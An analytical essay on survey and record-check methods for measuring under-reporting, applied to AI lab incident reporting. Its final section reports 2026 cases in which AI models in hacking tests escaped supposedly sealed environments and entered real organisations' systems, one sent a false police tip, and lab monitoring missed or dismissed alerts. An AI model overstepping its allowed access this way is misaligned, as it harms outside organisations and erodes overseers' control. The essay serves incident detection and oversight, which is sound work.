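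These answers give three estimates of how many people have done something. Suppose 10% of respondents admit to a practice. On average, respondents guess that 30% of their colleagues have done it and that 25% of those would admit it. The three estimates are then 10%, 30%, and 10% ÷ 0.25, or 40%. The researchers combined them by taking the cube root of their product, which is about 23% in this example.

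To reward honesty, they also promised each respondent in one group a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice and said its size would depend on how truthful the answers were. A formula known as the Bayesian truth serum set the amount, giving credit to answers that turned out to be more common than respondents as a group predicted. The other group heard only that the researchers would make a donation. The table shows four of the ten practices, and the combined estimates come from the group with the incentive.

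| Practice | Admitted, no incentive | Admitted, with incentive | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Claiming to have predicted a surprise finding | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

The incentive clearly raised admissions for only two of the ten practices, one of which was claiming to have predicted an unexpected result. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be due to chance. The researchers asked for the truth and rewarded it at the same time, so they could not tell which mattered.

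The gap between admissions and the combined estimate is widest for the worst behaviour. For falsified data, the estimate is about five times the admitted rate, while for unreported measurements it is about 1.2 times as high. People may hide what they are most ashamed of, which would explain this pattern, but suspicion of other researchers alone could also have widened the gap. Two of the three estimates rely on guesses about colleagues, and the respondents doubted the integrity of research at other institutions more than that of their own.

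Other surveys gave different figures. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz surveyed German psychologists in 2016, using different wording and a different definition of prevalence, and found that fewer than 10% had left out measurements. A repeat of the original survey in Italy a year later found 48%. Part of the dispute is about what to count. A psychologist who left out a measurement once in 20 years and one who does it in every paper both answer yes, so the share of people who have ever done something is a poor measure of how often it happens. Some omissions are also defensible.

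An AI lab can learn about particular events by asking its engineers, "Do you know of an incident on another team that may not have been reported?" Several people may describe the same incident, so someone has to remove the duplicates. Asking what share of teams had an unreported incident last quarter is less useful. An answer of 30% might show the lab that it has a problem, but it contains no date, model or transcript. Engineers asked about rival labs would mostly be guessing from the news.

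### Hospitals that see each other's reporting rates

England has shown hospitals their incident-reporting rates beside those of their peers for more than a decade. A 2010 sample of the National Patient Safety Agency's *Organisation Patient Safety Incident Report* uses an imaginary hospital, AnyTown, which had reported 4.4 incidents per 100 admissions over six months. The median among 46 large hospitals was 5.4. A chart marked the highest and lowest quarters of reporters. The text under it said that organisations that report more incidents usually have a better safety culture, and urged managers to encourage staff to report.

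Hospitals in England filed more than a million incident reports in 2013, compared with about 67,000 between 2003 and 2005, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* Comparing hospitals with their peers may have contributed to the increase, but its effect is hard to isolate because the national system was new in 2003, successive governments were promoting patient safety, and no group of hospitals went without the feedback. Publishing the figures seemed to influence when hospitals reported. NHS England's *NRLS organisation patient safety incident reports* (2022) notes that many sent in large batches every six months, close to the cut-off dates for publication.

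General hospital trusts still recorded incidents at very different rates between January and March 2026, from 9 to 124 for every 1,000 nights patients spent in hospital (NHS England, *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication*, 2026). Care at one trust is unlikely to be nearly 14 times as dangerous as at another. NHS England warns that a low rate may mean staff are not recording incidents and that a high one may reflect a more open culture.

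A ranking of AI labs could mislead in the same way. Suppose one lab has 40 incidents in a year and reports 80% of them, while another has 60 and reports 20%. The first lab would report 32 incidents and the second 12, so a ranking based on those reports would make the second lab look safer even though it had more incidents.

A high count can also mean that a lab has many incidents. If the lab's own monitoring found most of the events and most were minor, good detection is the more likely explanation. If most were serious and outsiders found them, the count is a bad sign.

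In the English data, reporting rates were higher at hospitals where staff said managers encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told them what had changed as a result. Rates were lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. These correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.26 in either direction, and they don't show whether the hospital's practices or its reporting rate came first.

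### Competitions among trainee doctors

Two American hospitals made the comparison more personal. *Improving Pediatric Resident Safety Event Reporting Using Quality Improvement Methods* (Mattes, Sauers-Ford and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with 39 trainee paediatricians in California who together filed about one report a fortnight. The team put up a whiteboard where trainees could note events to report later, emailed everyone a chart of the latest totals and renamed incident reports "safety catches". It also ran a contest with a $50 prize for whoever filed the most reports in two weeks.

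Reports rose from 0.9 to 5.7 a fortnight, while those from trainees in other departments stayed at 12.6. Although the prize rewarded quantity, the hospital's analysts found no duplicates among the new reports and none that described a non-event. Many incidents probably still went unreported, since Mattes and colleagues estimated from published rates that the hospital had about 40 adverse events involving children every fortnight.

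At Duke University, trainees filed 74 reports in the year before the hospital introduced a financial incentive and 1,288 in the year after. The target was an average of two reports per trainee a year, and 57% of trainees earned the payment (Turner, Bae and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Resident and Fellow Engagement in Patient Safety*). The annual number of reports then stayed between 1,234 and 1,350 for two more years. Trainees may have stopped reporting once they had met the target, though the plateau could have other causes.

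Neither project shows what comparison achieves by itself. Rumack notes in *Incentives Can Drive Change in Residents' Patient Care* that Duke also introduced a new reporting system, a training module and scorecards that compared reporting between training programmes. Separating these effects would require a randomised trial. Sinaiko, Barnett and colleagues (2020) ran one on a related problem, a pilot with 56 oncologists described in *Association of Peer Comparison Emails With Electronic Health Record Documentation*. They tested emails showing how often each doctor recorded the stage of a patient's cancer compared with colleagues. Researchers can easily count missing entries in that setting because they can see which patients' records lack a stage, but nobody has a comparable list of missing AI incidents.

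### Why letters about prescribing are different

Most of the well-known successes of peer comparison concern behavior other than reporting. Letters to family doctors in England who prescribed many antibiotics cut their prescribing by 3.3%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%*. Torrente, Bustin and colleagues ran a trial in Argentina with 1,811 doctors who often gave older patients nimodipine for cognitive impairment, a use that evidence does not support. Doctors who received emails comparing them with their peers reduced their prescribing relative to those sent only information about the risks.

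Public ratings can affect organisations too. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, followed 1,183 American hospitals. In the year after receiving a negative public rating for how well their record systems guarded against medication errors, hospitals improved by 8.4 percentage points more than the comparison hospitals.

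These results don't carry over directly to incident reports. Health systems can count a doctor's prescriptions without relying on her to report them, so she can lower her figure only by prescribing less. An engineer writes her own incident reports, so if her manager tells her that her team has more incidents than others, she can lower the number by running safer tests or, more easily, by not reporting incidents. The message has to be that her team reports less than its peers, as in the AnyTown example, and even then she could raise her figure with trivial reports.

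Comparison can also annoy people. UCLA Health describes a five-month study of 199 primary care doctors, some of whom were told how their patients compared with colleagues' patients in scheduling preventive tests. The comparison lowered those doctors' job satisfaction and did not improve their performance.

### When comparison lowers the count

People who learn what is normal may move towards it, whether they start above or below it. Researchers who study prescribing usually avoid the risk of encouraging low prescribers to prescribe more by writing only to high prescribers. The Australian trial in *Nudge vs superbugs* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2025) sent letters only to family doctors whose prescribing was in the top 30% for their region, so it could not show how low prescribers would respond to learning that their colleagues prescribed more.

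A 2007 experiment on electricity use suggests an answer. Wesley Schultz and his colleagues told Californian households how their consumption compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the light users' notes as a sign of approval. An AI lab that reports 12 incidents and learns that its rivals report four might similarly decide it has been too thorough. The two American hospital projects had little chance of revealing this effect, because almost all of their trainees were reporting little to begin with.

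Stating a typical number on the form carries the same risk. If the instructions state that labs of a similar size report three to five incidents a quarter, a lab with 20 may list only its five worst, and a lab with one may add two software bugs to avoid looking careless. Both reports then look normal, and the regulator can't tell the labs apart.

Competition could make this worse. If a public table ranks AI companies by incidents, each gains by reporting slightly fewer than its rivals. English hospitals have less reason to do this, because a national body tells them that more reports are a good sign and they depend less on winning customers. There is no comparable evidence on rival firms, so the danger is plausible but unmeasured. Rivals can also prompt each other to look harder for incidents. In 2026, one AI lab's disclosure led another to search its own records.

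Comparing labs' efforts to find incidents would be safer than comparing their incidents. For each lab, a table could show the share of transcripts reviewed, how long it took to find an incident, and how many incidents staff found before an outsider did. A lab could not increase the share reviewed by not reporting incidents, although it could still review transcripts carelessly.

### Anonymous reports and indirect questions

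If people stay silent because they fear the consequences, letting them report anonymously addresses that fear more directly than telling them that everyone makes the same mistakes. *Survey on Asking Sensitive Questions* (Höglinger, Jann and colleagues, 2013) lists studies that measured how many people concealed something embarrassing. In face-to-face interviews about benefit fraud, 75% misreported, compared with 54% on a paper questionnaire about drink-driving. Misreporting seems to be lower when no interviewer is present, but the drink-driving figure shows that it can remain high.

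An anonymous report hides the reporter's name from everyone, while a confidential report reveals it only to a few people, who promise not to share it. The Californian children's hospital does not allow anonymous reports, because its analysts need to ask the reporter questions and explain what came of the event. An AI lab can accept anonymous reports more easily, because a note that gives a transcript number may contain all an investigator needs. But if only three people had access to the test in that transcript, the number could also identify the reporter.

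Indirect methods protect people who answer truthfully. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance determines some of the answers. Suppose a lab asks 300 engineers, "In the past three months, did you see an AI incident that nobody reported?" Each engineer privately rolls a die. Those who roll a six say yes whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the die.

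If π is the true share of engineers who saw such an incident, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (5/6)π. If 80 of the 300 say yes (26.7%), π is (0.267 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833, or 12%, which is about 36 engineers. The protection widens the margin of error to about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. With 30 engineers it would be about 19 points, which is too wide to be useful.

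A list experiment needs even more people. Half the engineers see four harmless statements and say how many apply to them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.78 and 1.90, the difference implies that the sensitive statement is true of 12% of engineers. With 150 people in each half and a typical spread in the answers (a standard deviation of 0.9), the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

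In the crosswise model, which needs no die, an engineer reads the sensitive statement beside one with a known probability, such as "My mother was born in January or February", and says only whether her two answers are the same or different. *Pouring water into wine* (2019) describes an attempt to validate this method in a community panel survey. The method's weakness is careless answering. If one engineer in ten chose at random, the estimated share who had seen an unreported incident would be 5% even if nobody had seen one. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann found false positives of this kind in 2017 when they used the model to ask about things that almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ.

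The table shows whether each technique gives a lab something to investigate.

| Technique | What the lab receives | Can it identify an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving wording | Ordinary reports | Yes |
| Answer scale | A number or frequency | Only with a follow-up question |
| Feedback on reporting rates | More or fewer ordinary reports | Yes |
| Confidential report | An account from someone it can contact | Yes |
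| Anonymous report | An account without a name | If it contains enough detail |
| Estimates about peers | A percentage | No |
| Randomised response, crosswise model or list experiment | A percentage with a margin of error | No |

A percentage can still be useful, because it indicates how much staff leave unreported. If an indirect survey suggests that 36 engineers saw an unreported incident in a quarter when only ten filed reports, the lab knows that its reports are far from complete, although several of the 36 may have seen the same event. The lab could then promise confidentiality to half its teams and repeat the survey to see whether the promise helped. With only a few hundred engineers, though, the estimate would have to fall a long way before the lab could distinguish the change from chance.

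## Checks against records: false reports, wrong dates and tired respondents

An indirect survey can show a lab that incidents are missing from its reports, but not which ones, or whether the existing reports are correct. To find out, the lab needs a record check, which compares what people report with an independent record of what happened. Survey researchers have run such checks on hospital stays, household purchases and employment. They found that people leave out real events, place others in the wrong period, and sometimes answer no because they have learned that answering yes leads to more questions.

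### Two ways to run a check

Researchers can measure completeness by taking events they know happened, such as stays listed in hospital files, and asking the people involved about them. They can measure precision by looking in the files for each event that people report.

A study that uses only one of these designs can badly mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people were in hospital last year. Ten of them forget to mention it, and nine others report a stay that didn't happen that year, perhaps because they are thinking of the year before. A researcher who starts with the 100 patients finds that people under-report by 10%, and one who starts with the 99 reports finds that 9% are false. Neither can see that the errors nearly cancel out, leaving the survey's total only one short of the true number.

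In *Inferring health interview response bias from imperfect record checks*, Marquis (1978) argued that in published studies of hospital stays, an incomplete design can determine whether a study finds underreporting or overreporting, and random errors can determine how large the problem looks. For example, if a clerk fails to match a correct report to its file, the study counts a remembered event as forgotten.

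An AI lab could run the check in both directions. It could list the incidents found in a log review and count how many its engineers had reported, then look for each reported incident in the transcripts. If the lab has already deleted a transcript, nobody can confirm a true report, so precision looks lower than it is. Checks against hospital files mostly don't have this problem.

### What people forget

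The National Center for Health Statistics' *Comparison of Hospitalization Reporting in three survey procedures* (1963) describes a check of household reports against hospital files in Detroit. The researchers picked residents who had been in hospital during the past year, excluding those who had only had a normal delivery, and interviewers asked their households about hospital stays. Families failed to mention 17% of the stays with the standard questionnaire. They missed 12% in a more intensive interview that covered each family member in turn, and a form sent by post afterwards reduced that to 9%. Families who filled in a form by themselves missed 16%.

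With all three methods, people were more likely to leave out a hospital stay the longer ago it had ended, and omissions rose sharply after 40 weeks. People were also more likely to omit stays that lasted a day, did not involve surgery or had an embarrassing cause. The intensive interview improved reporting of longer stays but not of one-day stays.

Importance had a similar effect on reports of chronic illness. An earlier study, summarised in the National Center for Health Statistics' *Reporting Health Events in Household Interviews* (1974), found that people did not report about 45% of the conditions in their medical records. They were much more likely to report conditions that worried them, lasted a long time, limited their work or required medication.

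The effect of time is less certain than that of importance. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound (2002), in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, cite studies of car accidents, crimes and visits to doctors in which longer recall periods produced more errors. But they also cite a 1970 crime study in which the length of the period mattered for robberies but not for assaults, burglaries or larcenies. Some later studies of other topics found no effect. Marquis re-examined the hospital evidence and concluded that the loss over time might be small or nonexistent.

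Mathiowetz and colleagues suggest that a complicated history causes more errors than the passage of time alone, because similar events interfere with each other in memory. The Detroit results fit this, since reporting was considerably worse for people with three or more stays than for those with one or two. An engineer who has run 200 similar tests since July may therefore have more trouble recalling one odd result from last week than a colleague has recalling the only test they ran, in July.

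Asking about a long period can also reduce reports of recent events. Neter and Waksberg (1964) studied how Americans reported home repairs and alterations in an experiment for the US Census Bureau. People asked about six months reported substantially fewer jobs for the latest month than people asked only about that month. Perhaps people put less effort into each month when asked about six. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because the latest month was equally recent for both groups. An annual AI incident questionnaire could therefore miss some of December's incidents as well as January's.

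### Real events in the wrong period

Telescoping means placing an event in the wrong period, usually by remembering it as more recent than it was. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, attribute it to helpfulness, since a respondent who isn't sure whether something happened within the survey period would rather give too much information than too little. The error can also go the other way. In the study that preceded the Detroit experiment, people seemed to misdate doubtful stays to before the start of the year and so left them out.

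Telescoping distorts reports on short periods most. Suppose a lab has ten incidents a month, and its engineers wrongly include four from just before the reporting period. A report on one month lists 14 incidents instead of ten, or 40% too many. A report on one quarter lists 34 instead of 30, or 13% too many. Forgetting lowers the count, and it tends to increase with the length of the period.

Sudman and Bradburn combined forgetting and telescoping in one formula. After *t* months, people report a share *a* × e^(−*b*₁*t*) of real events, where *a* allows for events they never knew about or won't mention and *b*₁ is how fast they forget. Telescoping multiplies the total by 1 + log₁₀(*b*₂*t*) ÷ *t*, where *b*₂ reflects how much people compress time. For furniture and large appliances, Sudman and Bradburn estimated *a* at 0.9, *b*₁ at 0.1 and *b*₂ at 2.5. With these values, the reported total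 should be 14% too low for a three-month period and 58% too low for nine months. Checks against a department store's records showed shortfalls of 11% and 47%. This is only a weak test of the formula, because they had fitted it to the same data.

Neter and Waksberg's experiment also tested bounding, a remedy for telescoping. At the start of each interview after the first, the interviewer tells the household what it reported last time and asks only about jobs done since then. If the household mentions an old job again, the interviewer can remove the duplicate. The table, from figures in Sudman and Bradburn, compares the number of jobs reported in ordinary, unbounded interviews with the number in bounded ones.

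| Cost of the job | Asked about one month | Asked about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | +30% | −12% |
| $20 to $99 | +62% | +21% |
| $100 and over | +56% | +32% |
| All jobs | +40% | −1% |

People asked about one month without a boundary reported 40% more repair jobs than people given a boundary. Most of the extra jobs were probably real but from earlier months. People hardly ever forgot large jobs, but they were as likely to misdate them this way as small ones. This may be because a new kitchen is a daily reminder that the work was done, but not of when. Mathiowetz and colleagues also note that a vivid event can seem more recent than it was.

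The 40% may be too high, because bounding requires repeated interviews and people may report less in each one. Households reported 9% fewer jobs in the third interview than in the second. If such losses lowered the bounded figures, the true excess for one month was about 15%. The estimate for jobs of $100 or more is 56% either way, though its standard error is 18 percentage points.

Bounding and consulting records, which usually carry a date, both remove old events from the count but do not bring back forgotten ones. Sudman and Bradburn found that records mainly reduce telescoping, while reminders and lists reduce omissions and may increase telescoping. Few of the studies they reviewed used both together, so they could not say how well the combination works.

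How much a wrong date matters to an AI lab depends on what the report is for. If an engineer reports a June intrusion as having happened in July, the intrusion is still worth investigating. The report counts as an error only because the intrusion falls outside the reporting period, and a time-stamped transcript can correct the date. But in a chart of incidents per quarter, the same mistake can create an increase that never happened.

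### Learning to say no

Many questionnaires use filter questions, which determine whether the respondent has to answer further questions. An AI incident form might ask, "Did a model use a password nobody had given it?" An engineer who says yes then has to give the date, the model, the system it entered and the person who noticed. After two or three rounds, she knows that a yes leads to more questions, and she may falsely answer no to avoid them. Researchers call this motivated misreporting.

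A questionnaire can make it harder for respondents to learn that a yes brings more questions. The grouped format does this by asking all the filter questions in a section before any follow-ups, whereas the interleafed format asks the follow-ups directly after each yes. Experiments have repeatedly found more yeses in the grouped format. *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey* (Eckman, 2021) cites a gap of 11.4 percentage points in an American web survey of 1,215 people. In a face-to-face survey of 304 people in Maryland, the gap was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

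The extra yeses in the grouped format may be inaccurate. People might falsely say no in the interleafed format, or they might fall into a habit of saying yes in the grouped one. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested both explanations by comparing answers from a German telephone survey with administrative data. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) reports that the sample came from government labour records and that 1,200 people received one format or the other. They answered 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, past jobs and sources of income, each with four follow-ups. The comparison strongly supported the first explanation and gave less support to the second. Eckman and colleagues describe it as the first clear evidence that grouping produces more accurate answers to filter questions, though they also found that the under-reporting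 does not always occur.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) could check some answers and saw no sign that grouping reduced errors in the filters. Respondents also left more follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format. The gap between the formats grew as respondents went through more filters, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. The risk is therefore small for a form with four filters and one easy follow-up each, but large for one with 30 filters and a page of technical questions after every yes.

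The US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which contributes to the official measure of inflation, uses the interleafed format in many of its sections. The median first interview takes 75 minutes. In one review, half of the interviewers said that respondents frequently or very frequently learned that a yes made the interview longer. Eckman could not experiment on the survey itself, so she gave 2,198 people a web version of three sections in either the interleafed or the grouped format. She used their answers to predict what the real respondents would have said in the grouped format, and estimated that the survey misses about five percentage points of purchases in those sections. The estimate assumes that volunteers in a web panel behave like people who answer an interviewer in person.

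Grouping also has drawbacks. Respondents in one set of test interviews preferred the interleafed format because they could think about one item at a time. Asking all of a questionnaire's filter questions first is awkward because people have to return to each subject later, so researchers usually group the filter questions within each section.

The same problem arises when people report several events of one kind. An engineer who has to describe one incident in full before being asked whether there was another knows how much work a second yes would bring. According to experiments that Eckman cites, asking how many incidents there were before asking for details of each collects more reports.

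In data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence that people who were reluctant to take part in a survey were especially likely to take this shortcut. Interviewers may take it too, since a no also saves them work. Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman (2015), in *Do interviewers manipulate responses to filter questions?*, examined how the share of answers that triggered follow-ups varied with interviewers' experience and the type of survey. A safety manager who has to take ten teams through the same checklist has a similar reason to hurry.

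An engineer at an AI lab probably has a stronger motive to answer no than someone answering questions about shoes, because a yes may lead to meetings, an investigation and a legal review. Grouping the questions hides the follow-ups only the first time, and by the second quarter she knows to expect them. Studies of later rounds of the expenditure survey found little evidence that answers got worse. That is mildly reassuring, but those respondents faced only more questions for answering yes.

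### Whether prompted reports are less accurate

Prompts could add false reports through acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content, or through suggestion, in which the question changes what a person believes happened. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed" group was more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. An AI incident form that asks when a model "escaped" could similarly turn a memory of a misconfigured test into something more alarming.

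The evidence on acquiescence is more reassuring. *Reporting Health Events in Household Interviews* describes an experiment with women in the Detroit area, whose doctors had recorded which of 13 chronic conditions they had. In half of the interviews, the interviewer answered each report of illness with an encouraging comment, such as "That's the kind of information we need." The researchers wanted to know whether this would just lead the women to say yes more often, whether or not they had the condition.

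Among women who had not finished high school and heard short questions, encouragement cut the share of conditions they failed to report from 39% to 23%. The share of absent conditions they wrongly reported also fell, from 14% to 11%, although that drop could be due to chance. Some of these apparently false reports were probably correct, because the doctors' forms were incomplete. Among women who had finished high school, encouragement increased omissions, from 44% to 58% with short questions. The researchers could not explain the difference. A lab full of graduates therefore has reason to test encouraging wording before relying on it.

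Precision did not fall in the Detroit hospital check either. With the standard questionnaire, families reported 431 stays that matched the files and 17 that did not. With the intensive interview and postal form, the figures were 510 and 16. Completeness rose from 83% to 91%, while precision stayed at 96% to 97%. But the researchers had selected families in which someone had been in hospital, so they could not count false reports from other families.

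Psychologists who study eyewitnesses, however, have generally found that people asked specific questions give more details and get more of them wrong than people who describe an event freely. In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment with word lists, category names likewise lowered the share of recalled words that were correct.

The difference may be due to how easy it is to guess. A student who sees the heading "weapons" can write down a plausible weapon without remembering it, but few people would mistakenly report a hospital, a month and an operation. If so, people would be more likely to report an AI incident falsely when they only have to tick "took an unauthorised action" than when they have to name the test run and the transcript. Nobody has yet tested this.

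### When the total is right and the reports are wrong

Suppose a lab had 100 real incidents in a quarter. An open question brings in 40 true reports and 5 false ones, while a list of incident types brings in 70 true and 30 false.

| | Open question | List |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 40 | 70 |
| False reports | 5 | 30 |
| Total reports | 45 | 100 |
| Completeness | 40% | 70% |
| Precision | 89% | 70% |
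| Real incidents still missing | 60 | 30 |

With the list, respondents report 30 more real incidents, but also make 25 more false reports. If they still report everything they would have reported in answer to the open question, 55% of the additional reports are true. The list is a good choice if the lab can check each report against its logs, but a poor one if the lab publishes the raw count.

The list's total of 100 equals the true number of incidents only because the 30 false reports happen to offset the 30 missing incidents. The number of reports divided by the number of real incidents equals completeness divided by precision, so the total is correct whenever completeness and precision are equal, whether both are 95% or 20%. If the lab checks the 100 reports and deletes the false ones, the data improve, but the total falls to 70, which is further from the true number.

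Real surveys contain the same coincidence. In Neter and Waksberg's table, the six-month total for all jobs without bounding was within 1% of the bounded figure, because the small jobs respondents left out offset the larger ones they misdated. In an example from Sudman and Bradburn, people reported just 30% of the purchases of housewares and small appliances that a store had recorded over about three months. Their total was still only 28% below the store's, so comparing only the totals would have put completeness at 72%. Most of their other reports matched nothing in the store's records, in some cases perhaps because they named the wrong store.

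### Reading a rise after a form changes

If the lab in the example switches from the open question to the list, its count rises 122%, from 45 to 100, even if its models behave the same as before. The count could even rise while incidents become rarer. If real incidents fell from 100 to 80 and the list performed equally well, the lab would receive 56 true reports and 24 false ones, a total still 78% higher than the 45 it counted with the open question.

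Checking the reports for accuracy would show that true reports rose from 40 to 70, but not whether there were more incidents or better reporting. The lab also needs a check that starts from known events. It could take incidents that its monitoring software detected independently and see what share staff had reported under each form. If that share rose from 40% to 70%, the estimated number of real incidents is 100 both before the change (40 ÷ 0.4) and after it (70 ÷ 0.7). The estimate will be off if the software mainly detects incidents that staff also find easy to notice.

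Running both forms at once, as the American crime survey did, gives a more direct comparison. If half of a lab's teams used the old form and filed 20 reports in a quarter, and the other half used the new form and filed 45, the new form would have produced 2.25 times as many. But with numbers this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.8. A usable figure would require pooled results from several labs or a public database. Each type of incident would also need its own ratio, because an example list might triple reports of minor workarounds and leave reports of intrusions unchanged.

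In the quarters after a form changes, incident counts can mislead in the opposite direction. The first report on the new form has no earlier list to check against, so staff may include incidents from before the reporting period. By the second report, the lab can remove incidents it has already counted, and staff have learned how much work each "yes" answer involves, so they may give fewer. The count could then fall even if the models are no safer, and the lab might present the fall as progress.

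Changes in the law can cause similar breaks. A higher national count in 2027 could reflect the new duties in New York and Illinois, more incidents or both. A database that records the form and rule used for each report would at least let readers compare reports made under the same conditions.

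## What AI labs found in 2026 after another lab disclosed an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own models, some of which had happened months earlier. These events amount to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who receives a treatment. The treatment here was a published example of an incident, which could prompt other labs to look for something similar. There was no comparison group, because every lab could read the news on the same day, but the order of events shows a good deal about what each lab was responding to.

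### From one disclosure to the next

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that OpenAI models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, were behind the agent's actions. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

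Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. The company looked for signs that its model, Claude, had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The review covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems.

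All three occurred in tests supplied by Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises for several AI labs. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving an OpenAI model. An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant labs by the end of July (Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*).

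| Case | How the lab learned of it | When it knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Internal alert | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents in Irregular's tests | Log review | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, one incident in Irregular's tests | Notice from Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, one incident in Irregular's tests | Notice from Irregular | By late July | 5 August |
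| Anthropic, a fourth incident in Irregular's tests | Further log review | August | 9 September |
| Google, three incidents in Irregular's tests | Notice from Irregular | By late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian government websites | Review of past tests | Mid-August | 23 September |

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found its own case without reviewing old records. According to a separate disclosure by OpenAI (2026), the institute began a round of hacking tests on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Staff may have been more alert that week because of the news, but live monitoring would probably have detected the transfers anyway.

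### What was already in the logs

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April. The evidence had been in the company's files for about three months, and staff found it a day after they started looking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents, so they could not have reported them either.

Reviewing logs is roughly an organisation's equivalent of recall. In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, students needed a category name to retrieve many of the words they still had in memory. Similarly, Anthropic's staff had the transcripts but no reason to search them for this kind of event until OpenAI described one. Transcripts don't fade as memories do, so staff can read about a January incident just as easily in August, provided nobody has deleted the transcript.

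Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run with outside suppliers. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If Anthropic had checked a random 10% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 34% chance of picking at least one of the four runs that attacked the same organisation, and a 10% chance of picking each of the other two incidents.

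Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software raises alarms throughout. The real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that watching for such behaviour was essentially Irregular's job, and that the company should have solved the problem before selling its services.

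Staff also have to recognise what an alert means. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, an American congressman, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let the tests continue both times. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, those alerts passed the detection stage but failed at attribution. A published example may help most at the attribution stage, because an engineer who has read about a test reaching a real company has a reason to take the next odd alert seriously.

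The example also shaped what Anthropic looked for. OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment, while Claude had used an internet connection that was open by mistake, and the cue was broad enough to cover both. But the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July was a different kind of event, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. This fits the fault-tree experiment, in which people who saw some branches of a problem tended to overlook the others.

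### The transcripts that the first search left out

In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the July search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly.

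The search was supposed to cover runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To choose them, Anthropic had to know which tests were connected, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about that. A lab that searches only where it thinks something could have gone wrong will tend to repeat its original mistake.

The completeness of a log review is the share of incidents whose transcripts are in the search, multiplied by the share of those that the search recognises. In July, the searched material contained three of the four incidents now known, and the search recognised all three, so completeness was 75%. Better cues, such as sharper definitions and longer lists of examples, would not have helped, because they could have improved only recognition, which was already 100%. To cover more incidents, a lab needs an inventory of its test environments,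 suppliers and log stores, so that somebody can tick off each one. Anthropic found the gap when it had to assemble a complete set for outsiders, which is a good reason for outsiders to request one.

The 75% is also a share of only the incidents Anthropic knows about today. If six more are still hidden, the July search found three of ten. Anthropic therefore widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. At 15 minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed 2.3 million hours. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

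The result is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. The search found all four known incidents, but one that catches only half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. The team also already knew what those four looked like. The formula for estimating a total from two incomplete lists gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four, but both searches looked for internet access, so both could have missed the same incidents.

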